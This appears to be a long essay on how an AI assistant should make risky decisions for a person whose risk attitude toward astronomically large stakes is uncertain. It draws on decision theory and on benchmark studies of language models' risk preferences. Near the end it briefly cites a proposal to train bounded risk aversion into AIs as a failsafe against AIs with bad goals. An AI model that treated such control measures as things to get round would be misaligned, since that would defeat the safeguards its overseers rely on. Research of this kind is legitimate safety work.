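Even if these arguments made her neutral about risk, she might still be unable to rank her options. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the total value of all future lives may have no defined average. Some probability distributions have such thick tails that the good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the average and the bad outcomes contribute minus infinity, which leaves the sum undefined. If the future is like this, plain expected value theory can't rank any two options. Sensitivity to risk is one possible solution, but Wilkinson instead proposes extending expected value theory so that it can still compare them.

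### Recklessness, timidity or inconsistency

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that any view Mara could settle on has uncomfortable implications. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

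She can respond to the offers in one of three ways:

- She can be reckless. However good a sure prize is, and however small a chance, she would give up the prize for that chance of something large enough.
- She can be timid. At some point she refuses a slightly lower chance of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- She can have intransitive preferences. She then prefers each ticket to the one before it but doesn't prefer the last ticket to the first.

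A person must be timid, be reckless or have intransitive preferences, because small reductions in probability add up. If she isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning, so a series of tickets, each better than the one before, leads from certainty down to any chance above zero. If her preferences are also transitive, she must prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes her reckless. A risk function like p² doesn't prevent this if she values years linearly. It reduces the weight of the final chance to about 4 × 10^−44, which is still far more than a prize of 10^50,000 years needs to outweigh the certain prize.

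The assistant can break up the test gamble in the same way. Mara starts with the sure option, and each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning it by 3.4% of its current level. The last column shows the average utility of each ticket if utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources.

| Trades made | Prize, as a multiple of present resources | Chance of getting it | Average utility on a logarithmic curve |
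|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 96.6% | 20.3 |
| 5 | 10^25 | 84.1% | 21.0 |
| 9 | 10^29 | 73.2% | 21.23 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 70.7% | 21.21 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 50% | 20.0 |

On this curve, Mara accepts nine trades and refuses the tenth. With linear value she accepts all 20, and with γ = 2 she refuses the first. If she accepts every trade but wants the sure option in the test gamble, her preferences are intransitive and she needs to revise at least one of these choices.

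Even within physical limits, Mara could make choices most people would find reckless. If value is linear and she has no aversion to risk, she should give up the sure option for a 1-in-10^22 chance of all the starlight within reach.

Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness and timidity are both implausible for many kinds of goods. A reckless theory conflicts with very plausible dominance principles, and it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above every guaranteed finite one. A timid theory tends to share the problems of an upper limit on value, such as extreme caution and a dependence on distant events. So before Mara rejects a view because the assistant has found an unpleasant implication, she needs to compare that implication with those of the alternatives.

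Mara could also refuse to base her decision on a theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This may be a sensible way for her to treat the devil's offers. But the assistant still has to choose an option in the test gamble, and setting the theory aside doesn't determine which one.

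### Whether reflection discovers an attitude or creates one

The order in which Mara considers these choices could determine what she concludes. If the assistant begins with the 20 trades, she may accept each of them and conclude that she should gamble. If it begins by asking whether she would stake 1/470 of the Sun's output on a coin flip, she may say no and then look for a trade to refuse. She could be consistent after either conversation, so consistency alone doesn't show that she has found her real attitude.

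Mara has no experience of astronomical resources, so she may have no real attitude toward them to find, and the conversation may create one. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised inconsistent answers, 46% of the responses were that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as support for the axioms because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. A skeptic could say that, in the second case, the experiment created a new preference. The students' final answers in the two sessions matched 72% of the time, compared with 68% for their first answers, which suggests that their answers became only slightly more stable with reflection.

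The best reply is that the assistant doesn't need a hidden preference. Benjamin and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who describes an idealized preference as an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". People form many of their values by thinking and talking, and those values are no less their own. On this view, a new attitude is fine as long as Mara formed it for reasons she accepts and it doesn't depend on something she would call irrelevant, such as which argument came first or whether the assistant wrote "but" or "and". The assistant can test whether it does.

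### Checking the procedure

Ideally, the assistant would repeat the process several times from the same starting point, presenting the arguments in a different order each time. It can't do this with Mara, because she can't forget what she has already heard. It could hold sessions weeks apart and vary the order, as long as it takes into account that her earlier conclusions will influence her later ones. It could also try different orders on people who gave similar first answers, or on a model that predicts Mara's responses. But those people may still differ from her in ways that matter, and the model is useful only to the extent that it accurately predicts her responses to questions she has never faced.

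Another check is to have two presenters argue for opposite conclusions. This would give Mara reasons on both sides, but the more skillful presenter could still persuade her of the weaker case, so the presenters should swap sides in some runs. The assistant should also look at what Mara chooses, not only which argument she says she prefers, because the two can differ. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people read arguments for and against independence. They rated the argument against it as more compelling, yet in one of the two problems most of them chose as expected utility requires.

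The assistant should also ask the person to reconsider answers that don't conflict, and ask whether she wants to return to answers she has given up. If she changes her mind in these cases as often as she does when her answers conflict, she is responding to the pressure of the questions.

Finally, the assistant should report the range of results rather than their average, because an average can clearly favor one option even when the person's reflection hasn't settled the matter. Suppose one run ends with γ = 0.8 and another with γ = 1.3. The risky option is then worth about 3 × 10^38 times Mara's present resources in the first run and about 10 times in the second. At the average γ of 1.05, it would be worth about 860,000 times her resources, which would favor the sure option by a wide margin even though one of the two runs favored the gamble.

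To do all this, the assistant has to be a very good philosopher. It has to know the main arguments and the replies to them, since Mara could become neutral about risk after hearing Thoma's argument and cautious again after hearing Wilkinson's. It has to check published calculations, explain a proof without making its premises sound more natural than they are, and notice when she has agreed to something she doesn't understand. It may also have to find objections that nobody has published, because the literature is young and a good reply to an argument may exist that nobody has found yet. Mara can't easily judge whether the assistant has done this well, because she lacks much of the expertise she is relying on it for.

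## Choosing for the person while the attitude is uncertain

Suppose that, even after much reflection and help from a very good philosopher, Mara still finds three views plausible: that the worth of resources grows linearly, that it grows logarithmically, and that it follows the γ = 2 curve and levels off early. She is also unsure how much she dislikes risk itself. The assistant still has to do something about the test gamble, even if it only waits.

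### Waiting and keeping options open

The assistant can keep asking with little loss to Mara if the offer never expires, but waiting is a gamble if the offer might disappear. On the linear view, a 1% chance of losing the offer lowers her expected resources by 5 × 10^37 times what she has now, far more than the sure option would give her.

Whether waiting is worth that risk depends on how likely the assistant is to choose wrongly now. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the linear view and the γ = 2 view are possible, and that the linear view has probability q. On each view, let the better option count as 1 and no change as 0. The sure option is then worth almost nothing on the linear view, and the risky option is worth ½ on the γ = 2 view. Choosing the sure option now loses q on average, and choosing the risky option loses (1 − q)/2. If waiting would certainly settle Mara's view, the assistant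 should wait as long as the chance of losing the offer is below the smaller of these two numbers. With q = 10%, it should accept up to a 10% chance of losing the offer. The highest chance it should ever accept is one in three, when q = ⅓. These numbers depend on a scale that gives both views equal weight, and a different scale would change them, as it does whenever one averages over curves.

The assistant could also avoid choices it can't undo. This works well if Mara can take the sure option today and stake it on the coin flip later, because she would then have 10^20 times her present resources and plenty of time to think. But if the flip is available only today, taking the sure option gives up the large prize forever. Both choices are then irreversible, and the rule favors the sure option only if a missed gain counts for less than a loss.

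### Buchak's Risk Principle

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that favors caution. Under her Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known. Otherwise, the chooser should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, so that nobody can fairly complain that the choice was too risky.

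Buchak's example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he doesn't need it to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to ride without belts.

Buchak tentatively suggests that a person can reasonably care at most five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, translates this limit into a risk function with r(½) = 1/6, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for a sixth of the improvement's full value.

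In the test gamble, this makes surprisingly little difference. On the linear view, the risky option is still worth 1.7 × 10^39 times Mara's present resources, so even the most cautious reasonable person would take it. To find where the choice changes on a CRRA curve with γ below 1, let x = 10^(20(1−γ)), which is the utility of the sure option when present resources have a utility of 1. The risky option is better if

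5/6 + x²/6 > x, or (x − 1)(x − 5) > 0,

which requires x to be above 5 and γ to be below about 0.965. Without any dislike of risk as such, the dividing line is γ = 1. Maximum caution therefore matters only if Mara's γ is between 0.965 and 1.

Her larger uncertainty is about what resources are worth, and the Risk Principle gives no cautious default for that. Buchak says that if you are buying ice cream for a friend and don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, any slight reason is enough to choose one. The principle matters much more when the chance of winning is tiny. With r(p) = p^2.5, a function Buchak uses as an illustration, and on the linear view, a 10^−15 chance of the large prize is worth about 320 times Mara's present resources, compared with 10^25 times if she is neutral about risk.

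Buchak admits she doesn't know why excessive risk should be open to complaint when excessive caution is not. She thinks the Risk Principle fits our considered practices, but people's behavior gives it little support. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a meta-analysis found that people are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) connected risky choices for another person with the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among different people. One could treat the Mara who wins the flip and the Mara who loses it as two people, and give priority to whichever is worse off. That would favor the sure option, but it would seem to do so even if Mara were known to like risk, when the Risk Principle requires the assistant to follow her attitude.

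Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the cautious default counts exposure to loss and ignores lost opportunity. A client whose financial planner is too cautious is less likely to lose her savings, but she is also less likely to get the high returns she wanted. Future income has the same kind of value as past income, so missing those returns also gives her grounds for complaint. Anyone who assumes that the loss matters more than the missed gain is already strongly averse to risk. If Mara's values turned out to be linear, she could reasonably complain that the assistant gave up an even chance of 10^20 times more, even though it had made her unimaginably rich.

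The seatbelt example also has a safe option, which choices about astronomical resources may lack. Buchak's climate example shows how the principle works without one. One policy carries a 5% chance of drastic warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people, and otherwise gives them 500. A stricter policy cuts the chance to 1% but otherwise gives them 0. The looser policy has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, the risk-weighted values are about −764 and −248, so the stricter policy is better. Neither policy is safe, and the cautious choice depends on the probabilities. An assistant deciding about the output of stars might likewise find that doing nothing is risky, because someone else will take whatever Mara leaves and might use it badly.

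Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it can even be permissible to take more risk for another person than expected utility recommends. This is easiest to justify when that person is vulnerable and has only bad options. If Mara were dying, the assistant might use this argument to defend a long shot. In the test gamble, her worst outcome is the life she has now, so the argument gives the assistant no reason to take extra risk.

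### Splitting and pooling the gamble

A stricter rule is to choose only what Mara would accept on every view she still finds plausible. With just two options, it gives no answer, because she would choose the risky one on the linear view and the sure one on the γ = 2 view. The rule is much more useful if the assistant can divide the gamble. Suppose Mara can keep 90% of the sure option and exchange the other 10% for an even chance of a tenth of the large prize. The table gives the certainty equivalents, as multiples of her present resources.

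| Worth of resources | r(½) | Sure option | Risky option | Keep 90%, stake 10% | Keep 1%, stake 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/2 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^39 | 5 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^39 |
| Linear | 1/6 | 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^39 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^39 |
| Logarithmic | 1/2 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^29 |
| Logarithmic | 1/6 | 10^20 | 4.6 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| γ = 2 | 1/2 | 10^20 | 2 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^18 |
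| γ = 2 | 1/6 | 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

Staking 10% is better than the sure option in every row, so if Mara's attitude is one of these six, the assistant can reject the sure option without knowing which one it is.

The views still differ on how much to stake, but a compromise loses little on either. If Mara keeps 1% of the sure option and stakes the rest, she gets about 99% of the risky option's value on the linear view. On the γ = 2 view, her certainty equivalent falls to 2 × 10^18 times her present resources, but utility is so flat at that level that she loses less than a billionth of a billionth of the utility she could gain. The compromise would work less well if her utility rose steeply up to 10^20 times her present resources and then stopped rising.

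Pooling can help when the gamble can't be divided. Suppose 67 people each face an independent test gamble and agree to split the winnings equally. The chance that they all lose is 1 in 1.5 × 10^20. Someone who is neutral about risk and has γ = 2 would prefer this to the sure option, and so would someone with linear or logarithmic values. If the gamble could be divided, Mara could get the same protection alone by splitting her stake among 67 independent flips, much as Samuelson thought his colleague should have divided his bet.

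Pooling fails if the flips aren't independent. If every gamble depends on the same unproven technology or the same political settlement, all 67 people win or lose together. A single offer may also be impossible to divide, for example if it depends on who controls a galaxy.

### An assistant for one person or for many

How cautious the assistant should be also depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI agents. A proxy represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, as an estate executor acts for a client. A tool is a product designed to get good results, and its makers either set its attitude to risk or let users choose from a few options.

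Clatterbuck and colleagues model a tool on a menu of retirement portfolios. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, $676,000 in a moderate one and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest losses along the way were 14%, 32% and 44%, respectively. An investor can use these figures to choose sensibly without knowing any theory of risk. They also list arrangements between a tool and a proxy, such as a proxy that refuses to copy unreasonable attitudes, or a default that adjusts partly to the user.

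Neither role fits the test gamble well, because Mara has no settled attitude for a proxy to copy and nobody has the track record with gambles over stars that a tool would need. If the makers set a default anyway, their own attitude to risk will largely determine which errors the assistant makes.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts for its individual user or for those who control many such agents at once, such as designers and regulators. She calls this the moral proxy problem. In one example, a rescue center can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose to save one person for certain.

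If a designer had to settle 100 independent cases of this kind at once, always taking the chance of saving three would save 150 people on average instead of 100. The probability of saving fewer than 100 would be about 1 in 2,300, the same as that of Samuelson's colleague losing money on 100 tosses. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for the designer should be neutral about risk in each case, while an agent acting for an individual user should sometimes be cautious.

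Both answers have drawbacks. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. If cars stayed in their lane because their drivers were especially averse to killing two people, they would kill about 300 people on average over 100,000 independent cases, instead of 200. But if designers impose risk neutrality, they settle a question on which reasonable people disagree, and subject users to choices they would not have made. Thoma points out that the usual way of building artificial agents, maximizing the expected value of a fixed objective, implicitly adopts the designer's perspective.

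The case for maximizing expected value is therefore strongest when an assistant follows one policy in many independent cases. If 100 people each faced the test gamble and valued resources linearly, always gambling would almost certainly produce vastly more in total than never gambling. But Mara would still have an even chance of getting nothing, and if she lost, the gains of about 50 strangers might not console her. If the winners shared their gains with the losers, she would benefit from the averaging too.

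Averaging also has limits at this scale. All the starlight within reach amounts to only about 470 large prizes, so there could never be millions of winners. If copies of one AI model make all the choices, a mistake in the model could make them all fail together. The designer then faces a single enormous gamble and has as much reason to be cautious as Mara has.

### When the outcome falls on other people

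If Mara would use most of the prize for others, it is not obvious that the choice should follow her attitude to risk. She may have the right to take risks with her own future but not with theirs.

In her discussion of climate policy, Buchak argues that we should presume future people to be as risk-avoidant as is reasonable, because we don't know their attitudes and they never authorized us to decide for them. One way to extend this to a group is to take only risks that every member would accept. Buchak sees some merit in that view but doesn't adopt it, because it gives no weight to less cautious people.

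In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about policy on emerging technology, Zhou (2026) proposes that a decision-maker should defer to the risk attitudes of the people affected when she knows them. When she doesn't know them and the choice is rare, she may use any permissible attitude if the choice affects few people, but must avoid risk if it affects many. When the choice is frequent, she must maximize expected utility. The test gamble is rare, so under these rules the assistant has some freedom if the gamble affects only Mara, and should avoid risk if it affects many people. But most of the people it could affect will exist only if the coin lands the right way.

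Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes gives no guidance in such cases. Suppose winning the large prize on a coin flip would create 10^40 people with good lives who would otherwise never exist. Each person's risk-weighted expected wellbeing depends on her level of wellbeing in both outcomes. She has no level of wellbeing if she never exists, so her risk-weighted expected wellbeing is undefined.

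One could reply that nonexistence counts as zero wellbeing. Each possible person would then have something to gain from the flip that might create her. If the assistant added up these gains, even Buchak's cautious default would favor the risky option. But Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have a level of wellbeing, and compares this to logic having a temperature.

Another reply is to ignore individual prospects and apply a cautious risk function to everyone's total wellbeing. Mogensen objects that this can override what everyone wants. In his example, two people have the same risk function and the preferences Allais described. One gets either $1 million for sure or a gamble that might bring her $5 million or nothing, and the other gets either a small chance of $1 million or a small chance of $5 million. These prospects can be combined into two packages so that both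 people prefer the same package, but the packages produce the same total wellbeing whichever lottery ticket is drawn. A rule based only on totals ranks the packages equally, so it permits the one that both people reject. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, not the final choice. Mogensen doubts that anyone who wanted to respect those people would require only that.

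A more complicated repair works out each person's prospects within each possible population, then weighs the populations by a cautious risk function. Mogensen gives a case with three equally likely states in which this goes wrong. With r(p) = p², the repair gives one gamble a value of 6.67. A second gamble differs only in adding Csaba, who has a life worth living, to one state. Csaba already exists in one of the other states, so adding him makes the populations in those two states identical. The repair then treats the two states as one event and applies the risk function twice, first to each person's prospects and then to the event. The value falls to 4.56, although the only change is the addition of a person with a good life.

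Mogensen knows of no better principle, though he doesn't claim that none is possible. He is willing to say that respect for attitudes applies to people who will exist whatever we choose, and that other cases belong to a more impersonal part of morality. On that view, the assistant should consider the attitudes of Mara and her contemporaries when it decides what risks to impose on them. For the 10^40 possible people, it needs a view about which outcomes are better and how much caution is appropriate in pursuing them. Mara's opinion may still count there, but as a moral judgment rather than as a preference about her own life.

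### A procedure for the test gamble

The assistant could combine these rules as follows.

1. Find out who would control the prize and whether anyone would be harmed. If the large prize is too likely to fall into bad hands, take the sure option.
2. Wait and keep asking Mara while the chance of losing the offer is smaller than the expected loss from choosing now. If she can take the sure option and stake it later, take it and continue the conversation.
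3. Try to divide the gamble or pool it with independent ones. If Mara can stake any share she likes, keep about 1% of the sure option and stake the rest, unless her curve is still steep at that level.
4. If the offer is indivisible and about to expire, separate the effects on people who will exist anyway from the effects on people who might never exist. Use known attitudes to risk for the first group. For the second, use Mara's considered moral view, and tell her that this is what the assistant is doing.
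5. Choose by the probability that the worth of resources is linear. If the alternative is γ = 2 and both views get an equal say, a risk-neutral assistant should gamble when that probability is above one third. With Buchak's most cautious reasonable attitude, it should gamble when the probability is above 5/11, or about 45%.

The last step is the least secure because it depends on giving the possible attitudes an equal say. The assistant should tell Mara which scale it used while she can still object.

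## Testing whether an AI model carries a person's attitude to larger stakes

An assistant could follow that procedure exactly and still choose badly for Mara if it misjudged her attitude to risk. Language models will answer questions about gambles on anyone's behalf, and their answers usually look sensible. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned anything about Mara, and harder still to tell whether what it learned from her small choices will hold when the stakes are larger.

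### What a test has to separate

A single answer rarely shows what a model's choice for Mara is based on. The choice could come from the caution or boldness the model shows no matter whom it chooses for; from a general picture of how people feel about risk, absorbed from its training text; or from what Mara has said.

Suppose Mara finds an even chance of gaining $6 million or nothing as good as a sure gain of about $270,000, as someone with $300,000 and γ = 2 would. In this made-up example, a tester puts the same question to a model in four ways and gets these results.

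| Whom the model chooses for | Certainty equivalent, as a gain |
|---|---|
| Itself | $3 million |
| An unnamed adult with $300,000 | $1.1 million |
| Mara, given her answers about smaller gambles | $1.1 million |
| A much bolder person, given that person's answers | $1.1 million |

The model is risk-neutral in its own choices and predicts that people will be more cautious, about as cautious as a logarithmic curve implies. But it gives the same answer for Mara as for anyone else, so it isn't using what she said. If Mara's true answer had been $1.1 million, the third row alone would have looked like a perfect prediction.

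### How models' own choices change with the stakes

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk, without telling them how much risk to accept. All twelve were risk averse, but their degree of risk aversion depended on which company had built them. Moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

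In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how risk aversion changes as the stakes rise. Their gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average payoff. They compared it with 41 sure amounts between those two prizes, asked each question 50 times, and raised the average payoff in steps from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the approximate risk premium as a share of the average payoff. The last two columns give the equivalent CRRA coefficient, assuming no wealth other than the prize.

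| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | γ at $10 | γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality at every scale.

The assistant would choose the risky option in the test gamble if it extrapolated from the $10 answers of either Claude model or of Gemini, but the sure option if it extrapolated from their $10 million answers. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that no experiment at a single scale can characterize these models. An investor who tested one with a small sum before giving it a whole portfolio could find it far more cautious with the portfolio than it had been in the test.

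Whether the models become more cautious as the stakes rise depends on the measure. If one adds Mara's $300,000 to the prizes, a 5% premium at $10 implies a γ of about 12,000, while a 15% premium at $10 million implies a γ of only about 1.2. The same problem made γ hard to measure in people. The largest stake, $10 million, is also only 33 times Mara's wealth, which is small compared with the stakes in the test gamble. All the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the models would treat a small chance of a large prize.

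Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the models become more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be copying people, who also do so when more money is at stake, or their training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences. If they are copying people, then part of what looks like a model's own disposition comes from its picture of people in general.

A model can answer consistently at one scale and still become more or less cautious as the stakes grow. In another experiment, the same researchers reworded a single small gamble in dozens of ways and varied the order of the options and the format of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, and its certainty equivalent for a gamble worth ten points on average moved by about 1.5 points depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts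 together or one at a time. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable model, but its table measures variation, and Opus 5 has the highest figures.) GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini still grew more cautious as the dollar amounts rose.

The steadiest models may just be calculating averages. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models on realistic stories, such as a pension fund choosing between a safe investment and a risky one. Among answers that chose the higher average payoff, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's never mentioned the story's details. Such a model is easy to predict, but it might also ignore what Mara has said about herself.

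A model's attitude to risk can also be consistent across different kinds of task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, so an assistant that used its own attitude in place of the user's would probably serve unusually cautious or bold people worst.

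### Choosing for people in general

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether nine models distinguish between beneficiaries by asking each to choose between a gamble and a sure payoff for itself, for a human user and for another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate the beneficiary's preference. The payoffs were abstract tokens, and the gamble paid ten on average. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because it switches from the gamble to the sure payoff between offers of 9 and 10. Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries.

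| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious for a person, so their picture of people does seem to differ from their own disposition. The other four, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, stayed close to neutral for everyone. That may be reasonable, since a person has little reason to be cautious about worthless tokens. But when the researchers made each token worth $10 to the person, Sonnet 5 became slightly more cautious and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change.

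An AI model can also misjudge a person's attitude to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two older models received people's demographic details and predicted more cautious choices than those people had made. An assistant with this bias might give Mara the sure option because it overestimates how cautious people like her are.

A model may give human-like answers for different reasons than people do. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the average is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play. Most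 of the models bid similarly small amounts, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its average payoff $21. At least 25 of the 28 models bid exactly that. A typical model therefore offered more for the short game than for the full one, although the full game pays at least as much for every sequence of tosses. The models probably bid low in the original game because they had learned what a reasonable answer to a famous puzzle looks like, rather than because they were consistently cautious about risk. They probably switched to calculating the average once it was finite.

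Asking the models to imagine being human helped only a little. Across the game's variations, it raised the number of humanlike patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, and most patterns didn't change. An assistant that passes a familiar test with familiar sums could therefore use a different method for the test gamble.

### Predicting one particular person

The best evidence that a model can learn a person's attitude to risk comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received that person's instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

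The copy given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given written instructions was right 71%. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. So the assistant should probably learn more from what Mara chooses than from how she describes her attitude. It also shouldn't rely on her to judge whether it has succeeded. When people chose which of the two copies should act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

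It is less clear how much of the 74% depends on information about the individual. If 70% of people choose the safer gamble in every pair, a model that always predicts the safer gamble will be right 70% of the time without using any such information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in predicted answers to personality questionnaires, where many models with low average error mostly gave answers typical of the population.

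People don't always give the same answer twice, which also limits how well any model can predict their answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier project that built AI agents of 1,052 Americans and judged each agent relative to how consistently the person repeated their own answers. If Mara gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, an assistant that matches 76% of her answers is doing very well.

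Two of the 13 new questions in Ellis and Huang's experiment multiplied the stakes of an earlier question by ten. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to what Mara's assistant has to do, but the assistant has to extrapolate across twenty orders of magnitude, rather than one, to evaluate the sure option in the test gamble.

Instead of letting a model infer Mara's attitude from examples, one could train a utility curve into it. Wang and colleagues suggest surveying the user to find the curve, but they tested the training step with curves they had chosen in advance. Training worked, but putting up to 40 sample choices into the prompt didn't, possibly because the models were much smaller than the one Ellis and Huang used. For a logarithmic curve, the best training method produced models that agreed with the target in 85% to 92% of new choices. Even the true curve would score only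 94%, because the sample choices contained some noise.

A model could reach 92% agreement whether it had learned a γ of 0.9, 1 or 1.1, so even that score would not settle which option to choose in the test gamble. The training also changed the models' answers about money more than their answers about risks to health, ethics and social life. If Mara would use most of the prize for other people, a curve that the assistant learned from financial bets may not apply to her choice at all.

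### Training an attitude at small stakes

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the questions, they told the models to treat dollar amounts that large as standing for correspondingly large amounts of resources. Mara's large prize would be about 3 × 10^45 dollars, well within the tested range.

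Before training, the main model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe option in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. The results depended on the method:

- Fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked answers, raised the figure to about 70%.
- Preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers, raised it to 52%.
- Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, raised it to 39%.

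This shows that training at small stakes can affect choices at stakes nobody has experienced. But the best models still failed to choose the safe option about three times in ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't consistent enough to rely on.

They were trying to instill the CARA curve that Dhoot and colleagues later used, on which an even chance of unlimited wealth is worth only about $69. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, proposed this kind of attitude as a failsafe against AIs with bad goals. They give the example of an AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. They admit that such AIs "might seem a little silly", but an AI's attitude can keep people safe without seeming sensible to them.

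A person with this curve would choose a sure $70 over the risky option in the test gamble, which is the kind of absurd result Rabin's theorem describes. A model that extended the curve perfectly across 98 orders of magnitude would be a terrible representative for Mara. Good generalization shows that a model has kept the attitude its trainers gave it, which could be the wrong one.

The curve is also unusually easy to extend. It reaches 99.995% of its maximum at $1,000, so larger prizes are all worth practically the same. If two gambles have the same bad outcome and both pay at least a few thousand dollars otherwise, the model only has to choose the one with the smaller chance of the bad outcome. That rule works just as well for 10^70 dollars as for $10,000. A logarithmic curve would be a harder test, because the model would have to weigh larger prizes against lower chances at every scale.

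Changing the format of the questions can undo the training. Dhoot and colleagues removed the usual menu of options, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or placed the decision inside a longer task. Two Qwen models trained with the earlier methods then chose correctly only 46% to 57% of the time. Training the models on a written description of the attitude raised this to 90% and 95%. On two Gemma models, however, the earlier methods did at least as well. One Gemma model trained on a description stopped calculating and was too cautious on every question where the options were nearly equal.

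Some of the caution the Gemma models learned about their own resources carried over to choices about a user's money. Carryover like this is a problem for Mara, so the company that builds her assistant has to test for it.

### A test for Mara's assistant

The tester should first split Mara's answers by the size of the gain. The tester could give the assistant her choices about gains of up to $3,000 and ask it to predict her choices about gains from $30,000 to $6 million, which is 20 times her wealth. Mara should answer the questions about larger gains twice, a few weeks apart, to show how consistent she is. The assistant's predictions should be more accurate than both the most common answer among people like her and the same model's predictions without her choices. Only the improvement over both is evidence that the assistant has learned something about Mara.

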